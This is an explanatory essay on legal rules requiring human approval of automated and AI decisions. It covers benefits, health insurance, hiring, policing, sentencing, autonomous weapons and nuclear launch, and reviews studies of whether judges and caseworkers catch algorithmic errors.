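Like the EU's AI Act, the memorandum excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, so it would not cover a federal version of Robodebt. The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 might. Under that act, an agency that finds a discrepancy by matching benefit records against other records generally can't cut a federal benefit until it has independently verified the information. It must also tell the recipient what it found and allow time to contest it, usually 30 days. The act doesn't specify that a person must do the verifying, but because payments continue if nobody verifies the match, it protects claimants better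 than the 2025 memorandum does.

### The April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the minimum practices in place or stop using the AI. FedScoop asked 28 of them about the deadline and reported the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs completed the required entries for 90 deployed high-impact uses and pulled back or retired four others. The State Department's inventory had no information about an appeal process for two of its high-impact uses. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy reclassified some uses as not high-impact, which exempted those uses from the requirements. Five departments, including Justice, Health and Human Services, and DHS, had neither replied nor published an update.

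DHS, which has more than 50 high-impact uses, published its updated AI inventory in July. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), the department moved a licence plate tool back to "pilot" status, although it had listed the tool as operational since September 2025. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt from the minimum practices. DHS also marked the appeal process "not applicable" for an airport screening tool.

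A chief AI officer may also waive a practice for one system after finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid, and the agency must publish a summary. As of April, almost no agency had used a waiver. Reclassifying a system is easier and removes all seven duties.

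DHS has since given its own chief AI officer a wider waiver power. The department's January 2025 policy prohibited staff from using AI output as the sole basis for denying a government benefit, ExecutiveGov reported. A revision that took effect in September 2026 lets the officer waive any requirement in the policy, including its prohibitions, if the waiver is consistent with law and government-wide policy. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objects in FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) that these waivers need no independent review and never expire.

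Agencies may also lack the staff for close oversight. Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). Instead, he would give agents minimal privileges and monitor them continuously. He was talking about agents on the department's networks, where monitoring can work well. A benefits office with similar staff cuts would find it harder to replace people with monitoring, because a wrongful deduction looks like a correct one until somebody checks the facts.

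### Why insurers need a doctor only to say no

Health insurance has the clearest approval gates in American law, and they apply only to refusals. Insurers often decide before treatment whether it is medically necessary. Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, AI may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make those decisions, and they must first consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. Software may still approve requests without human review.

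Other states followed with rules of varying strictness. Texas forbids insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse decision "wholly or partly". Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each denial for lack of medical necessity individually, using independent medical judgement. Nebraska forbids only denials based solely on AI, so an insurer there could still rely mostly on software. Federal rules for Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public insurance scheme for older people, also require a clinician with suitable expertise to review a denial for lack of medical necessity before the insurer issues it.

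One reason for treating denials differently from approvals is that a request for care normally comes from a clinician who has judged the care necessary. Unlike an approval, a denial by software overrules that clinician, who has probably examined the patient.

The insurer also has more reason to look for wrongful approvals, which it pays for, than for wrongful denials, which save it money and which few patients appeal. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 6.4% of nearly 50 million requests in 2023. Patients and providers appealed 11.7% of those denials and won at least partly in 81.7% of the appeals. Many wrongful denials must have gone unchallenged, though the success rate on appeal probably overstates the share of all denials that were wrong, because people are likely to appeal their strongest cases.

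Requiring human review only for denials also keeps the review workload small. At that denial rate, clinicians would review about 640 of every 10,000 requests, and the other 9,360 patients could get an answer immediately.

Automatic approvals can cause harm, since patients can suffer from unnecessary surgery and everyone pays for it in premiums. Software that can only approve may also influence denials, because every request it does not approve reaches the clinician already marked as doubtful. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had signed more than 300,000 denials in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said the process was for routine, low-cost claims. At the time, California already allowed only clinicians to issue denials. SB 1120 spells out what AI may not do but sets no minimum review time.

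What happens when nobody decides in time can matter as much as the approval requirement itself. California gives insurers five business days to decide an ordinary request and 72 hours for an urgent one. If an insurer misses the applicable deadline for a prescription drug request, the law treats the request as approved. In Medicare Advantage, a missed deadline counts as a denial, which the patient can appeal. A shortage of clinicians therefore costs an insurer money under California's drug rule but may increase its profits under the Medicare Advantage rule.

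State insurance laws don't reach employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves, and those employers' plans cover most Americans with insurance through work.

A benefits agency could also require human approval only for refusals and reductions. The first reason doesn't apply here, because no doctor has vouched for the claimant. But the agency does save money when it wrongly withholds €200, and a claimant who is short of money and time may never appeal.

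### California's test of human involvement

California's privacy regulator has broader rules for private businesses. The rules took effect in January 2026, but businesses that already use automated decision-making technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. Significant decisions are those that provide or deny jobs, loans and other financial services, housing, education or health care.

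The rules apply only if the technology replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it. A business avoids them if a person is involved who:

- knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

A recruiter who interviews the top 20 of 500 ranked applicants and never opens the other files would fail the second condition for the 480 people she rejected.

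The test resembles the one that EU and UK regulators use, but failing it has milder consequences than in the EU. The business may still automate the decision if it tells people beforehand, explains the system on request and lets them opt out. It doesn't have to offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the result. For some hiring and work-assignment decisions, it doesn't have to offer either the opt-out or the appeal if the system works for its purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. A business can therefore comply without a person approving any decision in advance.

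California legislators passed SB 7, which would have forbidden employers to rely solely on an automated system when disciplining or dismissing workers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025.

The regulations also exempt government agencies, smaller businesses and data that federal financial privacy law covers, so they don't apply to many bank loans. Federal credit law doesn't require a person to make the decision, but it does require a lender to notify a rejected applicant, generally within 30 days, and to give the specific reasons or tell her how to get them.

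### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado passed a broad AI law in May 2024, but no business has had to comply with it. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that the law's start date moved from February to 30 June 2026 and that the state's attorney general then agreed not to enforce it during a federal lawsuit. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless the lawsuit, brought by Elon Musk's company xAI, delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

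The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers decisions about education, jobs, homes, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. It applies whenever an automated output "materially influences" the decision, meaning the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. A decision is therefore not exempt just because a person is involved. A landlord who reads every application carefully but also relies on a tenant score has to comply in Colorado, though probably not in California.

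After an adverse decision, the business has 30 days to explain in plain language the decision and the technology's role in it. The person may then ask to correct wrong data and to have a "meaningful human review". The reviewer needs training, authority to change the decision and enough information to understand the main factors behind the output. The reviewer must also consider the available relevant primary evidence and may not "default to the system output". For a refused loan, the primary evidence would include bank statements as well as the credit score. This definition would rule out much of the review in Michigan's fraud cases, where investigators relied on averaged wages.

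But people get this review only if they request it after a decision has gone against them, and only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The 2024 law provided for human review of appeals where technically feasible, which is almost always. Under the new wording, an employer might argue that an hour of a trained reviewer's time is too expensive for each rejected applicant to a low-paid job. The act sets no deadline for the review, and the original decision stands in the meantime.

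The privacy group EPIC criticises the Colorado law for exempting many of the industries most likely to automate such decisions, and for leaving all enforcement to the attorney general. The law exempts most health care providers and insurers if they are subject to other specified rules, and it also exempts many fraud prevention tools. It is unclear whether the law's duties apply to a state benefits agency. The law lists public benefits but places the duties on "a person doing business in Colorado", a phrase that fits a contractor better than a state agency.

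### Canada's four levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds most federal departments. The Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers, introduced it in 2019. It covers systems that make administrative decisions about people or help officials make them, so advisory tools are included. It also covers programs that only follow written rules, even if they are too simple to count as AI.

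Before launch, a department completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Some questions measure risk, such as how vulnerable the people affected are, how long the effects last, whether anyone can reverse them, and how hard the algorithm is to explain. The points add up to a raw score, expressed as a percentage of the maximum. Other questions measure mitigation, such as consultation, data checks and procedures for appeal. A department that earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points may deduct 15% from its raw score. The result sets the level:

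| Level | Score | Expected effect | Who may take the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none; brief and reversible | The system |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate; short-term and probably reversible | The system |
| III | 51–75% | High; lasting and hard to reverse | Only a person |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high; irreversible | Only a person |

At Levels III and IV the directive creates a true approval gate. If no official decides, the department has no decision to enforce.

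If the benefits agency were a Canadian department, withholding €200 a month for a year would probably be Level II, because the amount is moderate and the agency can pay it back. The system could then act alone. The argument for Level III is that repayment wouldn't reverse all the harm, since a claimant who loses her flat in the second month doesn't get it back when the agency refunds her in the sixth. But the assessment rates the whole system, so this claimant gets the same level of protection as somebody with savings.

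The deduction for mitigation can also determine whether a person must make the decision. With a raw score of 58%, the agency's system would be at Level III. If the agency earned enough mitigation points, the score would fall to about 49%, and the requirement for a human decision would no longer apply. Dropping the requirement makes sense if the official is there only to catch errors that the mitigation prevents, but consulting experts about a system can't replace an official who is there to take responsibility.

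Departments can involve people in more decisions than the directive requires. Canada's immigration department uses software to approve the eligibility of straightforward visitor visa applications, but only an officer can refuse one. The department rated the system at Level II, where the directive would have allowed automated refusals. American states impose the same rule on health insurers, which can automate approvals but not denials.

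The directive doesn't apply to private companies. Since September 2023, Quebec has required businesses to tell people about fully automated decisions and let them put their case to an employee who can review the outcome. A federal bill on AI and privacy lapsed in January 2025.

| Decision | Rule | Required human act | Timing, and what happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal decision based on high-impact AI | M-25-21 | "Suitable" oversight; review on appeal where appropriate | Mostly afterwards; the decision takes effect |
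| US federal benefit cut after a data match | Computer Matching Act | Independent verification, not necessarily by a person | Before; payments continue |
| Denial of care in California | SB 1120 | A clinician decides | Before; a late answer breaks the law, and for drugs counts as approval |
| Denial of care in Medicare Advantage | Federal regulations | A clinician reviews | Before; silence counts as a denial, open to appeal |
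| Job, loan, home, education or health care in California | Privacy regulations | None, if the business offers an opt-out or a human appeal, or an exception applies | On request; the automated decision stands |
| Job, loan, home or public service in Colorado | SB 26-189, from January 2027 | Meaningful review, where commercially reasonable | Afterwards, on request; the decision stands |
| Canadian federal decision, Levels I and II | Directive on Automated Decision-Making | None | The system may decide alone |
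| Canadian federal decision, Levels III and IV | Directive on Automated Decision-Making | An official takes the final decision | Before; there is no decision |

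## Who must authorise arrest, detention and lethal force?

At the top two levels of Canada's directive, an official must make the decision before a department can enforce it. Arrest warrants have worked in much the same way for centuries. Police present their evidence to a magistrate under oath, and they have no warrant until the magistrate signs it. Rules on imprisonment and killing also require human decisions, though these are often broader than whether to act against one particular person.

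### What a magistrate has to judge

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution requires probable cause for a warrant, meaning enough reliable evidence for a reasonable person to believe that the suspect committed a crime. The magistrate must judge this from sworn facts, and an officer's stated belief that the suspect is guilty isn't enough. The Supreme Court has warned magistrates not to act as a rubber stamp for the police.

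In *Shadwick v. City of Tampa* (1972), the US Supreme Court let court clerks with no legal training issue warrants for minor offences. It required only that they be neutral, detached from the police and capable of judging probable cause. The Court was thinking of people, but software might meet the same conditions, and might be good at noticing details missing from an application, such as where the witness was standing.

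Police often don't need a warrant to arrest someone. American officers may arrest a person in a public place for a serious crime if they have probable cause. A judge must then review the arrest, usually within 48 hours, while the suspect waits in a cell.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

In 2018 a man stole watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. Police ran a still from the security video through a facial recognition program, which wrongly flagged Robert Williams's driver's licence photo as a likely match, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. Detectives put his photo in a lineup, and a security contractor who had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft in person picked him. A magistrate signed a warrant, and in January 2020 officers arrested Williams at his home in front of his wife and daughters and held him for about 30 hours.

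According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, Williams sued, alleging that the detective had misled the magistrate by leaving facts out of the warrant application and that the warrant should not have been issued because there was no probable cause. Like the benefits official who sees a debt of €2,400 on a screen, the magistrate was relying on information that someone else had selected.

The lineup added little to the evidence from the facial recognition match. Suppose a witness picks the culprit out of six photos 80% of the time. If the police have the wrong man, and he looks no more like the culprit than the other five do, she picks him about one time in six. Her choice is then nearly five times as likely if he is guilty, which raises an even chance of guilt to about 83%. Facial recognition makes her choice weaker evidence, because it searches a huge collection of photos for the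 face most like the culprit's. She might pick an innocent man found that way 70% of the time, and her choice would then raise an even chance of guilt only to 53%.

### More signatures or better evidence?

Detroit's police first responded to the Williams case by requiring more approvals. The department adopted a policy with "three independent sign offs", according to its statement quoted in Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). In February 2023 its officers still arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had nothing to do with, again after a face match and a photo lineup. The same resemblance may mislead all three reviewers, and the EU's requirement that two people confirm a biometric match has the same weakness.

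The city settled with Williams in June 2024 for $300,000 and a new set of rules. The settlement, attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), keeps the signatures but changes the evidence behind them:

- Police may search for a face only when investigating robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or the most serious kind of home invasion. The watch theft would not have qualified.
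- Two examiners and a supervisor must sign any match, and their report must state that it is a lead and not an identification.
- A supervisor must confirm that other reliable evidence points to the suspect before anyone holds a photo lineup. The witness must have seen the culprit in person, and the officer who shows the photos must not know which one is the suspect.
- A match and a lineup together can't justify an arrest. Police need further independent evidence, such as DNA or phone records.
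- Two commanding officers must approve the arrest or the warrant request in writing.
- The report on the match goes to the magistrate with the warrant request. It has to describe flaws in the image, any editing, and how many other photos of the same person are in the database.

To arrest a suspect identified by the software, police now need signatures from five officers and then a magistrate. The requirement for independent evidence probably protects the suspect more than any of the police signatures, because phone records placing him across town would stop the arrest even if all five officers thought the faces matched. The report also gives the magistrate reasons to refuse. For example, if the database holds six photos of the suspect and the program matched only an old one, the magistrate should doubt the match.

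The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) calls these rules the best practices in the country for police who insist on using facial recognition, which the ACLU considers deeply problematic in any form. The federal court can enforce the rules for four years. The police also had to audit arrests since 2017 that followed a face match and tell prosecutors about any that lacked independent evidence.

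### Why a risk score can't set a sentence

A Wisconsin judge referred to risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime, when he sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision. Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The charges arose from a drive-by shooting in which he denied taking part. The scores, which were included in his pre-sentence report, rated him high risk on all three of the program's scales. Loomis objected that he could not challenge a secret calculation and that he was being judged as a member of a group.

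*State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (Supreme Court of Wisconsin, 2016) upheld the sentence. It held that judges may consider a risk score, for example when assessing whether an offender could live safely under supervision, but the score may not determine the answer. Judges may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. In a separate opinion, the chief justice distinguished considering a score from relying on it.

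The court also required written warnings about the tool's "limitations and cautions", according to Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016). The warnings to judges state that the company keeps its method secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups rather than individuals, and that some studies have raised questions about whether the program disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk. They also state that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population and that its makers did not design it for sentencing.

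If 60 of every 100 people with a certain score reoffend, a judge can't tell from the score which 60. But judges also reason from groups, for instance when they assume that a young man with a long record will probably offend again. A better reason for the limit is that a sentence has to reflect the seriousness of the crime as well as the risk of another. A habitual shoplifter may be much more likely to reoffend than a man who killed his wife, but few people would want her to serve longer. Even with a perfect forecast, the judge would still have to decide how much punishment the crime deserves.

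Under *Loomis*, a judge counts as having decided the sentence if independent reasons support it, which is hard to check. The trial judge later said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. He may be right, but even he could hardly know. Judges often override risk scores, so they aren't simply following them, but a score can still affect a sentence that the judge later justifies on other grounds. A court could learn more by having judges record a provisional sentence before they see the score.

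Someone may also have narrowed the options before an official decides. US immigration authorities use risk assessment software to advise officers on whether to detain people facing deportation. Reuters reported in 2018 that the authorities had changed the software so that it no longer recommended release for anyone. Officers could still overrule it, but the people who made that change influenced every case.

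### Courts and AI in 2025

A 2025 Virginia law requires the judge or other responsible official to make every decision on pre-trial detention, sentencing and parole. This is a stricter rule than *Loomis* about who decides, but it is less specific about how, since it doesn't set out how much the human decision-maker has to do.

The federal judiciary's interim guidance of July 2025 warns judges against delegating core functions, such as deciding cases, to AI. That month two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew error-filled rulings. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published in October, they explained that staff had used AI in drafting and that the drafts were issued before the usual checks. Neither ruling sent anyone to prison, but both had legal force under a judge's name although nobody had properly checked the text.

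### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The US military's main rule on human control of weapons is *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2023). Its central requirement is that weapons be designed to allow the people who command and operate them to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive does not require a person to approve each strike. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", and explains how to get permission to build one. When the Pentagon issued the current version, Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the policy, said that it did not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system, according to Breaking Defense.

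People exercise judgement at several earlier points. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the military fields them. A substantial change to the algorithms or the intended targets requires a new review. The commander who uses the weapon must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. The weapon must finish its attack within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions, and if it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. This last rule is a conditional approval gate, like the escalation triggers in agent software.

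The directive classes a weapon as semi-autonomous, and exempts it from the senior review, if an operator has selected the individual targets or a "specific target group". A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but a model of tank does not. For example, an officer who sends a missile after a column of tanks she has seen on a screen has selected its targets, but if she sends it into a valley to destroy any tank of a certain model, the weapon selects them.

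Whether the officer has exercised judgement in the second case depends on what she knows about the valley and how long the weapon will search. If only enemy forces are there and the search will last ten minutes, she has in effect judged every tank the weapon could hit. She has not done so if farmers are returning with tractors and the search will last two days. The word "appropriate" allows for this difference, but it also makes a breach hard to identify. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and accountability problems of autonomous weapons.

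Requiring a person to approve each target would not guarantee much judgement either. In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported that Israeli officers had spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a system called Lavender marked for attack in Gaza, mostly to check that the target was male, though they knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and described the system as a database that analysts consult. The law of war requires attackers to do what they feasibly can to verify that a target is military, and to call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. If the report is right, officers approved each attack but made a real decision about few of them, because they could not assess either requirement in 20 seconds from a name and a score.

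### The American disputes of 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Senator Ruben Gallego's office quotes the memorandum's aim as being to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected to any revision that would shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgement.

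CSIS, a Washington research institute, argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. The 2023 directive doesn't apply to autonomous systems that aren't weapon systems, so software that only ranks targets for officers could fall outside it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours a more modest update to the definitions.

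A contract dispute earlier in the year raised the same question. The Pentagon wanted AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and Anthropic refused to drop safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the Pentagon's actions against the company in February and March as unprecedented and coercive. Since the directive permits autonomous weapons after review, a use can be lawful without a person approving each strike, so Anthropic's terms were stricter than the law. Letting a supplier set stricter terms is open to a democratic objection, because its executives aren't accountable to voters, but legislators who want a stricter rule have to write it into law.

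In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" a statutory duty. According to the Arms Control Association, weapons would have to allow human supervision and termination, and keep records of how they selected their targets. These requirements provide for monitoring and later review. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons.

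### Two more years in Geneva

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026 a UN conference in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that the chair, Julien Thöni, said the 128 participating states would start drafting an instrument. The states left open whether it will be binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to the Reuters report in The News International, *'Killer robots'* (2026). The conference decides by consensus, so a single country can block a text.

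The drafters will have to choose between requiring human approval of each attack and limiting the conditions in which weapons may be used. A duty to approve every target would prohibit some weapons that navies already rely on to shoot down missiles. Limits on area, duration and type of target would allow those weapons. Inspectors would struggle to verify compliance with either kind of rule, because a software update can allow a drone that previously waited for approval to attack without it.

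### Is it worse to be killed by a machine?

Many supporters of a ban would object to autonomous weapons even if they never made mistakes. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, put the dignity objection to the Human Rights Council in 2013. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Killing a person is compatible with respect for her only if someone has recognised her as a person and judged that there is sufficient reason to kill her.
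2. Software can't recognise or judge in that sense. It detects a pattern and responds.
3. So a killing that software decides on treats its victim as an object, even if she was a lawful target.

The first premise implies that much ordinary warfare is wrong, because artillery crews fire at map coordinates and bomber pilots at buildings without considering anybody there as an individual. A defender can answer that in those cases a person decided to attack that place at that time. But then the objection applies only to weapons that choose their own targets. It applies to a drone sent to find and kill armed men anywhere in a city, but not to one sent against a trench that the officer has observed, because that officer has made as much of a decision as an artillery gunner does.

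The main reply to the objection is that human crews may wrongly kill more civilians than autonomous weapons would. People under fire are frightened and tired, and they misread good information. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's computers had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. Suppose that in 1,000 strikes human crews would wrongly hit civilians 50 times, and an autonomous weapon 20 times. Keeping the human decision would then mean 30 more wrongful strikes, and the civilians killed in them would have had no say in whether human control was worth that risk.

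Commanders could keep the power to start an attack and let software stop one. If the software blocked 30 of the 50 wrongful strikes, civilians would be as safe as with the autonomous weapon, and a person would still have chosen every target. American insurance rules work the same way, since software may approve care but only a clinician may refuse it. Without the option of a software veto, and if the figures above were right, it would be hard to defend the human decision to the people living under those strikes.

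The assumption that machines will be better at distinguishing military targets from civilians also needs evidence from real fighting. Enemies disguise vehicles, jam sensors and move among civilians, and they adapt once they learn how a system identifies targets. The Pentagon's directive requires tests against "adaptive adversaries" for this reason, but a test can include only the tricks the testers have thought of.

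### When there is no time to ask

A software veto can't help if a person is too slow to start the defence. Suppose 12 missiles appear 25 kilometres from a warship, flying at 850 metres a second. They will arrive in about 29 seconds. An officer who needs five seconds to assess each missile can approve only five interceptions in that time.

The directive exempts such defences from senior review if operators supervise them, the targets are materiel (equipment, not people), and the purpose is to stop a time-critical or saturation attack on a crewed ship or a base. The officer decides beforehand, when she switches the system to automatic. She needs to know what else is flying nearby to decide well, because aircraft also count as materiel and may have crews. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery near the Kuwait-Iraq border mistook a British Tornado for an incoming missile and shot it down,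 killing both airmen. A British inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They approved the shot with little to go on besides the system's own classification.

Speed is a much weaker excuse for skipping human approval when an attack is planned. If a name has been on a target list for a week, an officer has had time to read the file. Militaries also create some of the time pressure themselves, because each side that automates leaves the other less time to think.

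The value of a gate in such cases depends on four quantities. Let *q* be the chance that the proposed action is wrong, *c* the share of wrong actions that the approver would stop in the time available, *W* the harm of a wrong action and *D* the expected harm from waiting. As protection against error, the gate is worth having if

*cqW* > *D*.

For the warship, *c* is close to zero and *D* may be the loss of the ship, so the gate fails. A nuclear launch is also urgent, since a missile can travel between continents in about half an hour, but *W* is enormous. Suppose a wrongful launch would kill 100 million people, a warning system is wrong once in 1,000 alarms, and a leader with ten minutes would catch only one false alarm in ten. The gate still saves an expected 10,000 lives per alarm. Waiting does comparatively little harm if submarines can retaliate later.

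### Nuclear weapons

Governments have come closest to agreeing on a human decision in the case of nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use them, according to the White House's account of the meeting. Their statement isn't a treaty and has no means of verification. The US Senate committee's draft bill would similarly bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

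Neither text prevents AI from influencing what the leader believes. The Senate draft leaves out the ban on using AI for nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in a separate bill. The Biden administration's 2022 nuclear policy was broader than the Lima statement because it promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to informing the president's decision, as well as those critical to carrying it out.

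The information given to the people who authorise force can matter as much as who holds that authority. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, could not launch anything, but his report would go to those who could. He knew the system was new, and he thought a real attack would begin with far more than five missiles, so he reported it as a false alarm.

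## Do human approvers catch the errors of algorithms and agents?

Stanislav Petrov could doubt the alarm because he had knowledge that the warning system lacked. Most approvers see only a long run of ordinary proposals, and they can fail by accepting a wrong one or overruling a right one. In studies of judges and caseworkers, overruling right proposals is the more common error. People who supervise AI agents tend instead to approve almost everything.

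### Bail judges who overrule the algorithm

In many American courts, a judge deciding on bail sees a risk score that estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or face a new arrest before trial. The score usually comes with a recommendation, which the judge is free to ignore. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases that came before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges rejected 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release someone and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

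The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because a strict judge who releases few people will also see few of them fail, meaning miss court or commit a crime. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants and 16 of them fail. If releasing the 80 people with the lowest scores, as the algorithm would, had led to only 14 failures, the judge's overrides did harm.

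The judge will have jailed some of those 80 people, and nobody knows what they would have done if released. In this city, cases reach judges more or less by chance. Some judges release nearly everyone with a low score, so their results show roughly how such defendants behave when free.

By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and the other 10% did better. Among those who did worse, overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of all the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

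This is a demanding and fair test of human judgement because the law in that city requires bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. It is less informative about sentencing or benefits, where an official may have a good reason to depart from an accurate prediction.

### Two trials of one score

Dozens of American jurisdictions use a score called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which is based on the defendant's age and eight facts about past offences and missed court dates. A local formula turns the score into a recommendation. In randomised trials, researchers showed the PSA to judges in some cases and withheld it in others.

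Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases from the trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. Seeing the PSA's recommendation had some influence on the court's decisions. When the PSA recommended cash bail, the court required it in 43% of cases without seeing the recommendation and 52% after seeing it. When the PSA recommended release without payment, the court still required cash in 15% of cases without seeing the recommendation and 11% after seeing it.

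Seeing the score did not make decisions significantly more accurate, however. There were about as many mistakes as before, whether that meant releasing people who then got into trouble or demanding cash from people who would have behaved. Following the score every time would have been worse, because it recommended cash bail for many more people who didn't need it. (These were interim results from about 40% of the cases in the trial.)

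The algorithm beat most judges in one city but lost to the court in Wisconsin, probably in part because the studies measured different things. Angelova and colleagues tested how well the algorithm ranked defendants, with the number of releases held fixed. The Wisconsin study tested the recommendations as issued, which also depended on the level of risk set as acceptable in the local formula. A score can rank defendants correctly and still lead to bail recommendations for too many of them.

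The Utah trial is newer and larger. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases in four counties, where judges decide from a file without hearing from anyone. The file contains the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer and whatever criminal record the judge looks up. Here the judges were harsher than the PSA. In 53% of the cases decided without the score, they required cash bail although the PSA would have favoured release. With the score, they did so in 46% of cases.

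Whether the change was an improvement depends on how bad an unnecessary demand for bail is compared with a new crime. The more harmful one considers bail, the more the results favour showing judges the score. Researchers therefore can't calculate an approver's catch rate for this kind of decision until somebody has decided which mistakes matter most.

The scores are also fairly weak predictors, which gives judges some reason to ignore them. In *Man and Machine*, a review of the field, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) cite tests of six pretrial tools. When a defendant who later failed was paired with one who didn't, the tools scored the first higher in 64% to 73% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. They conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges, who often override them, and find little evidence that judges rely on them too much. In one study they cover,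 the influence of the recommendations faded over time.

Experiments outside the courts point to a similar limit. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Human involvement helped when people were better than the AI at the task, but usually made results worse when the AI was better. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. This weakens the case for using a gate as a safety check on a system that outperforms its approvers.

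### Screeners who resisted wrong scores

Caseworkers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better. They decide which calls about suspected child abuse or neglect to investigate, with the help of a score from 1 to 20 based on the family's records. If the predicted risk that a child will end up in foster care is 18 or more, a caseworker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

For a time, a technical fault made the tool treat some information as zero, so screeners saw wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and found that screeners were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even if overriding it meant asking a supervisor.

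The screeners could do this because they had heard from the caller and could look up the family's records themselves, so they might still see a history that the tool had missed. The result has limits. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, and the result shows only that screeners were less likely to follow wrong scores, not that they caught nearly all of them.

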